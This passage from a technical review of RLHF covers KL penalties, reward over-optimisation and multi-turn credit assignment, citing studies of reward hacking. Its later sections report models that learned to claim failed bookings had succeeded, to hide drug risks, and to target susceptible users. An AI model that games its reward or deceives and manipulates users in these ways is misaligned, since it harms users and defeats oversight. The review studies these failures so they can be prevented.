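| 1 million | 0.0016% | 0.0005 | 23.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.000006% | 0.000003 | 94.6 | 63.1 | 63.1 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the score rises while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A stronger penalty does not prevent this, because for any $\beta$ some threshold makes the penalty negligible and the gain large. Nearly every response is the same as before, so users would notice no improvement. In the light-tailed case, extreme errors are so rare under the reference model that each extra point of score adds about one nat of KL divergence.

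The theorem also covers token-level policies, because transitions are deterministic and the return depends only on the finished text. Dividing the KL penalty among the tokens therefore does not protect against over-optimisation.

The KL penalty is useful when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If $r$ is quality $V$ plus error $X$, this factor is proportional to $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. When $X$ is independent of $V$, $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average effect at every level of quality, so the policy's responses are as good as if the reward model made no errors. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality then rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

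Independence is a strong condition, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient do not suffice. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have random errors that average zero, and all others have no error. The highest scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to 0.

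Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The scores that a model based on Pythia 1.4B gave to random token strings also looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. A policy would gain little from the best one they found. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03. It would also raise the KL divergence by more than 13 nats, because Llama gave the sequence a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out worse cases.

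If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward are often ones that people dislike. They conclude that the KL term alone does not explain why RLHF works. A bounded reward would prevent their catastrophic case, though they do not think training would necessarily find that case anyway. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A policy trained this way can make its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and doing so may earn more reward than keeping its other responses good.

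### Preference reward models in 2026

Better base models have not eliminated the problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the creative writing one from people's preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality during training.

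When the reward model was used alone, its score rose steadily, while both benchmark scores rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also appeared in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning. When the model wrote stories, the share of its reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

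Baldo and colleagues propose Dynalize, a method that adds penalties for such habits as they emerge. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model favours, and can add one new penalty. A second model checks every response for the listed patterns, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

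| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, steps 150–200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policies trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks, both at their best and late in training. One weakness is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling replies. When Kimi-K3 judged the replies instead, scores were still higher with penalties, falling from 4.13 to 4.05, compared with a fall from 3.85 to 3.59 without them.

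The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which a response without the known habits beat one with them, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Training against the new reward model led to the same rise and fall, mostly through different habits. This result is a reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated labelling, although the new comparisons came from a rule and the old reward model rather than from fresh human judgements.

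Their training loss also included a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, but the study did not vary its strength. The experiments therefore show that over-optimisation can occur in a current training setup, but not how much a stronger penalty would have helped.

### Why reasoning runs often drop the penalty

Many training runs for mathematics and code now use no KL penalty, or a tiny one. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), DAPO removes the penalty and DeepSeek-R1 uses a $\beta$ of 0.001. These runs compute the reward by checking the final answer. A correct answer remains correct however unusual the text leading to it, so the policy does not need to stay where a learned reward model is accurate. The penalty also discourages solutions that the reference model would rarely write, which may be the ones training is meant to find. Dropping it also removes the need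 to run a reference model.

Experiments partly support this choice. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with answer checks and no penalty. Its final accuracy on 500 test problems was 66.9%, almost identical to its best accuracy during training, 66.8% at an early-stopped checkpoint. In related runs with a penalty, a lower $\beta$ gave higher and more stable accuracy, but that penalty pulled the policy toward a sharpened version of the starting model rather than the starting model itself.

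The same paper shows that the outcome of training without a penalty depends on the reward. Mittal and colleagues also rewarded the model, again without a penalty, for writing solutions to which its starting version assigned a high likelihood. Accuracy reached 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%. Every extra token lowers the likelihood of a text, so the policy could raise its reward by writing less. When they removed this advantage by fixing the length, final accuracy was 60.0%. Like a preference score, the likelihood comes from a learned model, and the policy could raise it by shortening its answers without improving them.

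Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, report that the literature on checked answers is divided over the KL penalty. Some methods omit it to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves accuracy and stability. They add that without the penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate, as Korbak and colleagues argued about distribution collapse.

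Even when the reward comes from checking answers, further training can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked and began to fall, even though its training reward was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the new reference model, and tested four strengths of KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. With $\beta=1$, it neither collapsed nor improved.

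They blame this on the reverse KL, which only mildly penalises a policy for dropping solutions that the reference model could write. If a policy kept only solutions making up a tenth of the reference model's probability, with their relative proportions unchanged, its reverse KL over a whole solution would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 0.23, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At $\beta=1$ it would exceed the reward for any answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because DAPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. In the experiment, raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which measures how much of the reference model's range the policy has lost.

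Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, keeps the old solutions in the training data by including a correct response written by the reference model in each group. This alone stabilised training. ARMOR also trains a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which raised accuracy further but did not prevent a collapse when used alone. On the 2025 AIME, which they did not use to choose checkpoints, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for this model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

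Huang and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation, but by Lambert's definition it is closer to overfitting, because the reward and the test both measure correct answers. Their result shows that a reverse KL penalty may not preserve a policy's variety, but not how well the penalty keeps a policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate.

### Whether dense rewards are easier to game

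Giving rewards earlier in a response, without changing its total reward, does not change the best policy or how much that policy can gain from the reward model's errors. Earlier rewards can still help the policy find both those errors and real improvements sooner.

In an idealised example, a response has ten segments, and each segment's score is the sum of a quality and an error, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. Choosing the best of four whole responses raises the expected total score by 4.6 and moves the policy by 0.64 nats. Choosing the best of four options for every segment raises the expected total by 14.6 and moves the policy by 6.4 nats. In both cases, half of the gain is quality and half is error, and the score rises by about 5.8 for each unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so dense rewards are no more or less exploitable here for the distance moved. The example leaves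 out errors that grow as the policy moves, which are the ones that make quality fall.

Dense rewards create a new weakness when their total depends on the number of steps in a response. Suppose a step-level reward model estimates the chance of success at 0.3 before the solution begins, 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. The policy then restates the second step four times, and the estimate stays at 0.8.

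| Reward for the solution | Two steps | Two steps and four restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the step scores | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Average of the step scores | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Lowest step score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the changes in score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the step scores together strongly rewards padding. Averaging them removes most of the incentive, but repeating an above-average step still raises the reward. Using the lowest score removes the incentive, but improving any other step then doesn't increase the reward. Rewarding changes in the score is potential-based shaping, and restating an earlier step adds no reward unless the reward model wrongly scores it as progress. The KL penalty may do little to prevent this repetition, because language models usually assign high probability to text that repeats an earlier passage.

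Such totals help to explain the padding Wu and colleagues saw without their relevance reward, and Yin and colleagues saw before they rescaled their segment rewards. The collapse in Mittal and colleagues' likelihood experiment is the opposite case, because the total favoured short texts, even though the policy received it as a single reward for each response. How a reward adds up over a response can therefore matter more than when the policy receives it.

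Scoring more often does not by itself make a reward model robust. In one version of Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier conversation in view, so it could penalise repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once. The policy's reward was the average of the reply scores, applied equally to every token, so the experiment did not test finer credit assignment.

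### What a single KL figure hides

A KL budget for whole responses limits the total amount of change but not its kind. For example, if the reference model begins 0.1% of its replies with "Okay" and the policy begins 60% of its own that way, with no other change, the divergence is 3.5 nats. Choosing the best of 90 reference responses with an excellent judge gives the same divergence, as does a shift of 0.0175 nats at each of 200 tokens.

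Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-$n$ sampling only at a much higher KL divergence. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward.

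Averaging over responses also hides rare behaviour. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy that wrote a greatly overrated response once in 250 times had a divergence of only 0.057 nats, so a researcher who looked only at the average would think the policy had barely changed.

The token-level log-ratios contain more information than their sum. In the "Okay" example, the first token's log-ratio is $\ln 600$, or about 6.4, while the tokens after it have log-ratios of zero, so the habit would stand out. The "galactic" stories could be harder to catch, because a story can drift towards space over several sentences, each only slightly less likely under the reference model, until "galactic" is an unsurprising next word.

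## When the episode is a whole conversation

The bandit and sequential formulations assign the same value to any given policy only when the policy's own tokens determine the next state. In a conversation, the user's next message is random, and its probability depends on what the model wrote. A reward for the next response alone leaves out that response's effects on the rest of the conversation.

### What changes and what survives

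Let $x_h$ be the user's $h$-th message, $y_h$ the model's reply, and $s_h$ the conversation up to and including $x_h$. If $U$ gives the probability of each possible user message, a conversation of $H$ exchanges has probability

$$\rho(x_1)\,\pi(y_1\mid s_1)\prod_{h=2}^{H}U(x_h\mid s_{h-1},y_{h-1})\,\pi(y_h\mid s_h)$$

Unlike the transitions within a single response, the factors $U$ do not drop out, and the value of a reply is an average over them:

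$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{finished conversation})\mid s_h,y_h\big]$$

where $\pi$ writes the remaining replies. This value depends on the user and on how well the policy handles the rest of the conversation. A reward model that scores $y_h$ by itself represents neither.

Some of the earlier mathematics still applies. The factors $U$ don't depend on the network's weights, so REINFORCE can still multiply the gradient of every token the model wrote by the conversation's final score. These factors also cancel from the ratio between the policy and the reference model, because the user is the same for both. The KL penalty on a conversation is therefore the expected sum of the penalties on its replies, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

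### A question that loses the comparison and wins the conversation

Suppose a user sends the message "Write to my landlord about the heating," and that half the people who send it want a repair and half want a rent reduction. The model can guess and write a letter immediately, or it can first ask which one the user wants.

Each finished conversation gets a score from 0 to 1. A right guess scores 1, and a wrong guess, which the user has to correct, scores 0.4, so guessing averages 0.70. If the model asks instead, one user in ten gives up, which scores 0. The others answer and get the right letter one exchange later, which scores 0.9, so asking averages 0.81.

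A rater who sees only the next message might score a finished letter 0.6 and a clarifying question 0.2. Training on those scores teaches the model to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

Asking isn't always better than guessing. If the model guesses correctly with probability $p$, guessing earns $0.4+0.6p$, which beats 0.81 once $p$ exceeds about 0.68. The value of asking also depends on how well the model uses the answer. Suppose that after receiving the answer, the current policy writes the right letter only 60% of the time and earns 0.3 the rest of the time. Asking is then worth $0.9\times(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3)\approx0.59$, and the model should keep guessing until it learns to use answers.

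Shani and colleagues use the same kind of example to argue against collecting preferences turn by turn, because a rater can hardly judge a question without seeing the user's reaction and the model's next reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) measured one such case. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply immediately gave code with steps nobody had requested, while the other asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and asking a question did not complete the task. When the researchers simulated the next few exchanges and scored the results, the reply that asked a question did clearly better.

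### Preferences between whole conversations

The most direct remedy is to compare finished conversations. Shani and colleagues do this without Bradley–Terry scores, which imply that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), trains a model to predict which of two conversations a judge will prefer. It then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat in these comparisons when a KL penalty is included. The policy in effect plays against itself, holding two conversations from the same opening. The preference model compares them, and a critic that estimates one value per reply assigns credit.

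In the main experiment, one T5 language model played a teacher and another played a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. For the single-turn baselines, it compared two replies at the same point in a lesson and was instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation.

Gemini Ultra compared lessons from models trained with ordinary RLHF on whole conversations with lessons from models trained with single-turn RLHF. It preferred the whole-conversation lessons 54.8% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 82% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models. A variant of MTPO beat the whole-conversation RLHF policy 71.2% of the time at the smaller size and 86.1% at the larger. Because Gemini Ultra also labelled the training data, these figures measure how well each method learned that model's preferences, not whether anyone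 would learn more from the lessons.

Showing the judge how the conversation would continue did little to help single-turn training. In another baseline, the researchers continued the lesson from both replies and had the judge compare the endings. With a smaller judge, whole-conversation RLHF beat this version 59.2% of the time and the version without continuations 60.1% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as training changes the policy, because the continuations reflect the old policy.

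### Learning from the model's own conversations

An approach that takes less computation is to treat everything before the last reply in a recorded conversation as a fixed prompt and train only that reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that the model then learns to continue conversations containing another model's replies, but in use it must continue from its own replies, including its mistakes. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and test inputs covariate shift.

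Their algorithm, REFUEL, lets the current policy $\pi_t$ talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen exchange. It draws two replies there, $y$ and $y'$, and finishes the conversation once from each. A reward model scores both conversations, and the new policy $\pi$ minimises the squared error in

$$\frac1\eta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx R-R'$$

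where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. As in DPO, comparing two replies to the same text cancels the normalising constant, so REFUEL needs no critic. The difference in final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in value. In the landlord example, a question that ends at 0.9 might face a wrong guess that ends at 0.4 or a right one that ends at 1. Those pairs give differences of 0.5 and −0.1, and over all possible pairs the average is $0.81-0.70=0.11$.

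Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five exchanges, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. Four of the runs used the same regression loss but differed in where the earlier replies came from and which replies they trained on.

| Earlier replies come from | Replies trained | Win rate, first exchange | Win rate, fifth exchange | Average over five |
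|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dataset | last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| the dataset | any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| the current policy | last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| the current policy | any (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change added about 2.7 points alone, and together they added 5.1. These gains are modest given that a single win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The way win rates changed over the conversation is more convincing. Training the last reply on recorded histories gave the best win rate at the start of the conversation and nearly the worst at the end, and REFUEL reversed this. From the fourth exchange on, the REFUEL model also had a higher win rate than the 70-billion-parameter model.

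A policy can gain from training on its own earlier replies even when they don't influence the user's questions. In a second experiment, the questions came from existing datasets and didn't change with the model's replies. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, 82.8% on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. The best alternatives trained with the same loss reached 80.2% and 73.4%.

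### How far to look ahead

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating a limited number of further exchanges, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The conversation's score is task success plus an AI judge's rating of how interactive the model was, minus a penalty for length. The rating might reward questions even when they don't help, so the important control used the same score components without simulating future exchanges. It did worse than the runs that simulated them.

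The best-performing variants, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also beat the same model prompted to ask questions. Online DPO raised accuracy on difficult mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

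CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the starting model, but on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. In the landlord example, a needless question is the mistake of asking when a guess would probably be right.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests how far ahead to look when rewarding replies in emotional-support conversations. The simulated user has an emotional state and a state of understanding, and both change after each reply. The method, NeMo, tries each candidate reply by restoring the simulator to the current point and continuing for one, two or three exchanges. It then rewards the improvement in the user's two states, weighted by what the user currently needs.

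Looking two exchanges ahead worked best. Using the change after only one exchange lowered the average user score from 79.1 to 75.4. Some help takes effect late. For example, a user who is too upset to consider advice may first need a comforting reply. Looking three exchanges ahead captures more delayed effects but mixes in the results of later replies. Choosing PPO's $\lambda$ involves a similar tradeoff between bias and noise.

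On CollabLLM's document-writing task, performance generally improved as the look-ahead grew from one further exchange to three. Wu and colleagues recommend two partly because simulation takes a lot of computation, so two is not a general optimum. The best length presumably depends on how soon a reply's effects appear and how unpredictable the user is.

Bo and colleagues also compared their method, which scores each reply by its own continuation, with one that samples complete conversations and gives every reply the conversation's final advantage. Their method worked better for the same number of simulated exchanges. Treating a response as one action does little harm when the response ends the episode. But when someone else's decisions come between replies, giving the whole conversation a single advantage makes it harder to tell how much each reply contributed.

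### Turning the conversation back into single replies

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, recover something close to the bandit formulation by changing the reward. Their method, IterPO, has two steps, which it repeats:

1. Put the current policy to use, record complete conversations, and train a model to predict the final reward from each reply and the text before it. This model estimates $Q^\pi$.
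2. Run ordinary single-turn GRPO, with the predictions as the reward for each reply.

The second step doesn't require a user because the predictions already average over the ways the rest of the conversation could go. Each reply is again a single response with one score, although the conversation is still sequential from one reply to the next.

The guarantee behind this is the standard policy improvement theorem. Suppose that in every state, the new policy's replies have an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's. Then having the new policy write the first reply and the old one write the rest cannot lower the expected final score. Neither can having the new policy also write the second reply, then the third, and so on, so the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation. The theorem assumes exact values, so errors in the learned model weaken the guarantee.

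The landlord example shows why the method must repeat both steps. In the first round, asking is worth 0.59 and guessing 0.70, so training makes questions rarer. But training also improves the letters the model writes after hearing an answer. In the next batch of conversations, asking may be worth 0.81, so training favours it. This works only if the policy still asks sometimes. Jiang and colleagues warn that a nearly deterministic policy provides little evidence about alternatives, and suggest collecting data with deliberately varied prompts. That data would need a correction, because a different policy would have written the replies.

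The IterPO experiments used six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each side and four rounds of 400 conversations. The reward shrinks by 10% for each further exchange, which favours quick agreements. The baseline in the table applies GRPO to each reply without crediting it for later rewards.

| Task | Starting model | GRPO on single replies | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
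| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the best result of the methods tested on every task except CaSiNo, where a method that learns from whether each negotiation reached agreement scored 0.54. Shorter negotiations explain only part of the improvement over the starting model, because the final deals were also better before discounting. Accounting for later exchanges mattered most in three tasks where the parties divide several items or settle several issues, but it made no difference in CaSiNo, which is also a task of this kind.

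### Simulated users, scarce labels and noisy credit

Single-turn RLHF can sample any number of responses to a stored prompt. A conversation needs someone to reply, and most of these experiments use a language model to simulate the user. The policy may then learn the simulator's habits rather than people's. Bo and colleagues tested their policy on simulated users whose needs shifted in unfamiliar ways. Its lead over RLVER, the strongest competing method, fell from 12.2 points to 3.5, so some of the original lead probably came from matching the training simulator. But people who read complete conversations preferred its support to RLVER's on most of the qualities they rated.

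IterPO can learn from recorded conversations with real users, so training doesn't need a simulator, but each round takes as long as collecting a new batch of conversations. In the experiments, however, a language model stood in for the users. Longer conversations also don't make a reward model reliable. Baldo and colleagues' policies still exploited the reward model in conversations with a simulated patient.

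Human labels for conversations are scarce as well. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on them gets few examples of a model contradicting itself or forgetting an instruction over several exchanges. Comparing two long conversations also takes an annotator much longer than comparing two answers.

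*MUSIC* fills the gap with synthetic pairs. Two language models play the user and the assistant, and in one version of each conversation a hidden instruction makes every reply slightly worse. Adding 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones produced a reward model better at choosing replies during a conversation. But Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the synthetic conversations and judged the outcome. Mistakes made on instruction may also differ from the ones models make unprompted.

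For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected about 32,000 human preference annotations for conversations that mix text and images, covering both single turns and whole conversations. They found turn-level preferences easier to model than preferences over whole conversations. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. If the same is true of text-only conversations, it weakens the evidence from any experiment that used an AI judge to compare whole conversations.

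Credit assignment also becomes noisier. Suppose a conversation's score is the sum of independent, equally variable contributions from five replies. For any one reply, four-fifths of the variance in the score then comes from the other four, and the user's unpredictability adds more noise. A reward for eventual success may be so rare at first that the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with rare rewards by starting with short conversations. They split mathematics and coding problems into pieces that a user reveals one at a time. They began training with complete problems and increased the number of pieces only when the model's average reward reached a set fraction of its initial level.

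They also found that rewarding only the final answer gives the model no reason to hold back when information is missing, since a guess may earn a reward and declining to answer earns nothing. A longer episode therefore doesn't by itself teach a model to wait. Their method withholds necessary information in some conversations and rewards the model for declining to answer. In tests on problems revealed piece by piece, their performance measure rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of correctly declining rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

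### When immediate feedback rewards false hope

People may also rate a reply before they know whether it helped. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant advises simulated shoppers who can't see the products' features. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may be pleased to hear that one has it and find out only after buying it that it doesn't. If shoppers rate the assistant before they buy, it gets a higher rating by raising their hopes than by describing the product accurately.

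Liang and colleagues trained one set of models on such immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation of the outcome. They defined true utility as 0 if the shopper buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the shopper's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one model or the other.

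| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback would miss the problem: people liked both assistants equally until they learned what they had bought.

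The simulated outcome need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's words can change it only through the shopper's decision. A false claim about 8K can change the shopper's beliefs but not the product in the simulation. The task suits this method unusually well because a table lists every product's features, and no such table exists for the effects of advice about a career or a marriage.

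### When later reward favours influencing the user

Giving credit for later exchanges makes a clarifying question worthwhile because the question changes what the user does next, but it can also reward manipulation. If a message makes a user less likely to complain three exchanges later, a conversation-level formulation increases the reward for that message whether the model solved the problem or persuaded the user that there was none.

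In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved almost entirely acceptably, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, the user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. The model learned to claim success, to act as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, then decides, and later gives feedback. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and so gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In this setting, the longer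 episode created the incentive, because the model's first message earned its reward through the user's later action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated feedback is unrealistic.

But a model can learn to manipulate users even in a short episode. Two of the four settings had only one exchange, and in those the model learned to encourage users' self-destructive wishes or to endorse their political views, however extreme. The underlying cause is that some users give positive feedback to harmful replies, and a longer horizon gives the model more ways to obtain that feedback.

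The behaviour can also be hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background and behaved well with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety data into training did little to stop the behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked better, though in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation.

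### Approval instead of later reward

*MONA* (2025) proposes keeping the foresight but changing where it comes from. Its name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The policy optimises each step separately, with no credit for later rewards. The reward for the step has two parts:

$$r^{\text{MONA}}(s_h,y_h)=r^{I}(s_h,y_h)+r^{A}(s_h,y_h)$$

The reward for each step combines the immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The model can still learn to ask a clarifying question, because the overseer can see why it would help. Training does not reinforce a hidden plan with a later benefit, because neither part of the reward increases when the plan succeeds.

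*MONA* describes the approval as a kind of reward shaping. Unlike potential-based shaping, it can change the best policy. Training does not add up rewards from later steps, so the approval determines which long-term behaviour the policy learns.

The landlord example with two more replies and invented approvals shows both the protection and its cost.

| First reply | Score of the reply alone | Average final rating | Overseer's approval | MONA reward |
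|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and write a letter | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask what the user wants | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Guess, and convince the user that the guess is what they need | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| Send rough drafts of both letters | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.30 |

Rewarding the next reply favours guessing, rewarding the final rating favours persuasion, and MONA's reward favours asking the question. But sending the two drafts would have served the user better, and the policy doesn't learn to do that because the overseer mistakes them for unfinished work. An agent trained on outcomes can discover strategies its overseer would not have thought of, and MONA gives up the useful ones along with the dangerous ones.

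The teaching experiment by Shani and colleagues gives some idea of how much performance is lost by optimising one step at a time. Their single-turn baseline closely resembles MONA, since a judge compared replies by their expected effect on the whole conversation and the policy learned one reply at a time. Whole-conversation RLHF beat this baseline narrowly with the smaller models and clearly with the larger ones. However, the experiment was not designed to test MONA and offered little opportunity for harmful long-term plans.

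MONA also does not prevent single-step gaming. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate tradeoff, on the grounds that single-step gaming is easier to address. The flattery in Williams and colleagues' single-exchange settings would still earn a high reward if the reward came from the user's approval.

Liang and colleagues distrust predictions and want hindsight feedback to be given after the outcome, whereas MONA relies on a prediction so that the outcome cannot reinforce a plan nobody understood. The two approaches are easier to reconcile when the overseer is not the user. The shoppers predicted badly because the assistant controlled what they knew. An overseer with the table of product features could have rejected the false claim about 8K before anyone bought a television. MONA is hardest to apply when even a well-informed overseer cannot tell which reply will help. Outcome-based training is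 least trustworthy when the model can influence the rating that serves as the outcome.
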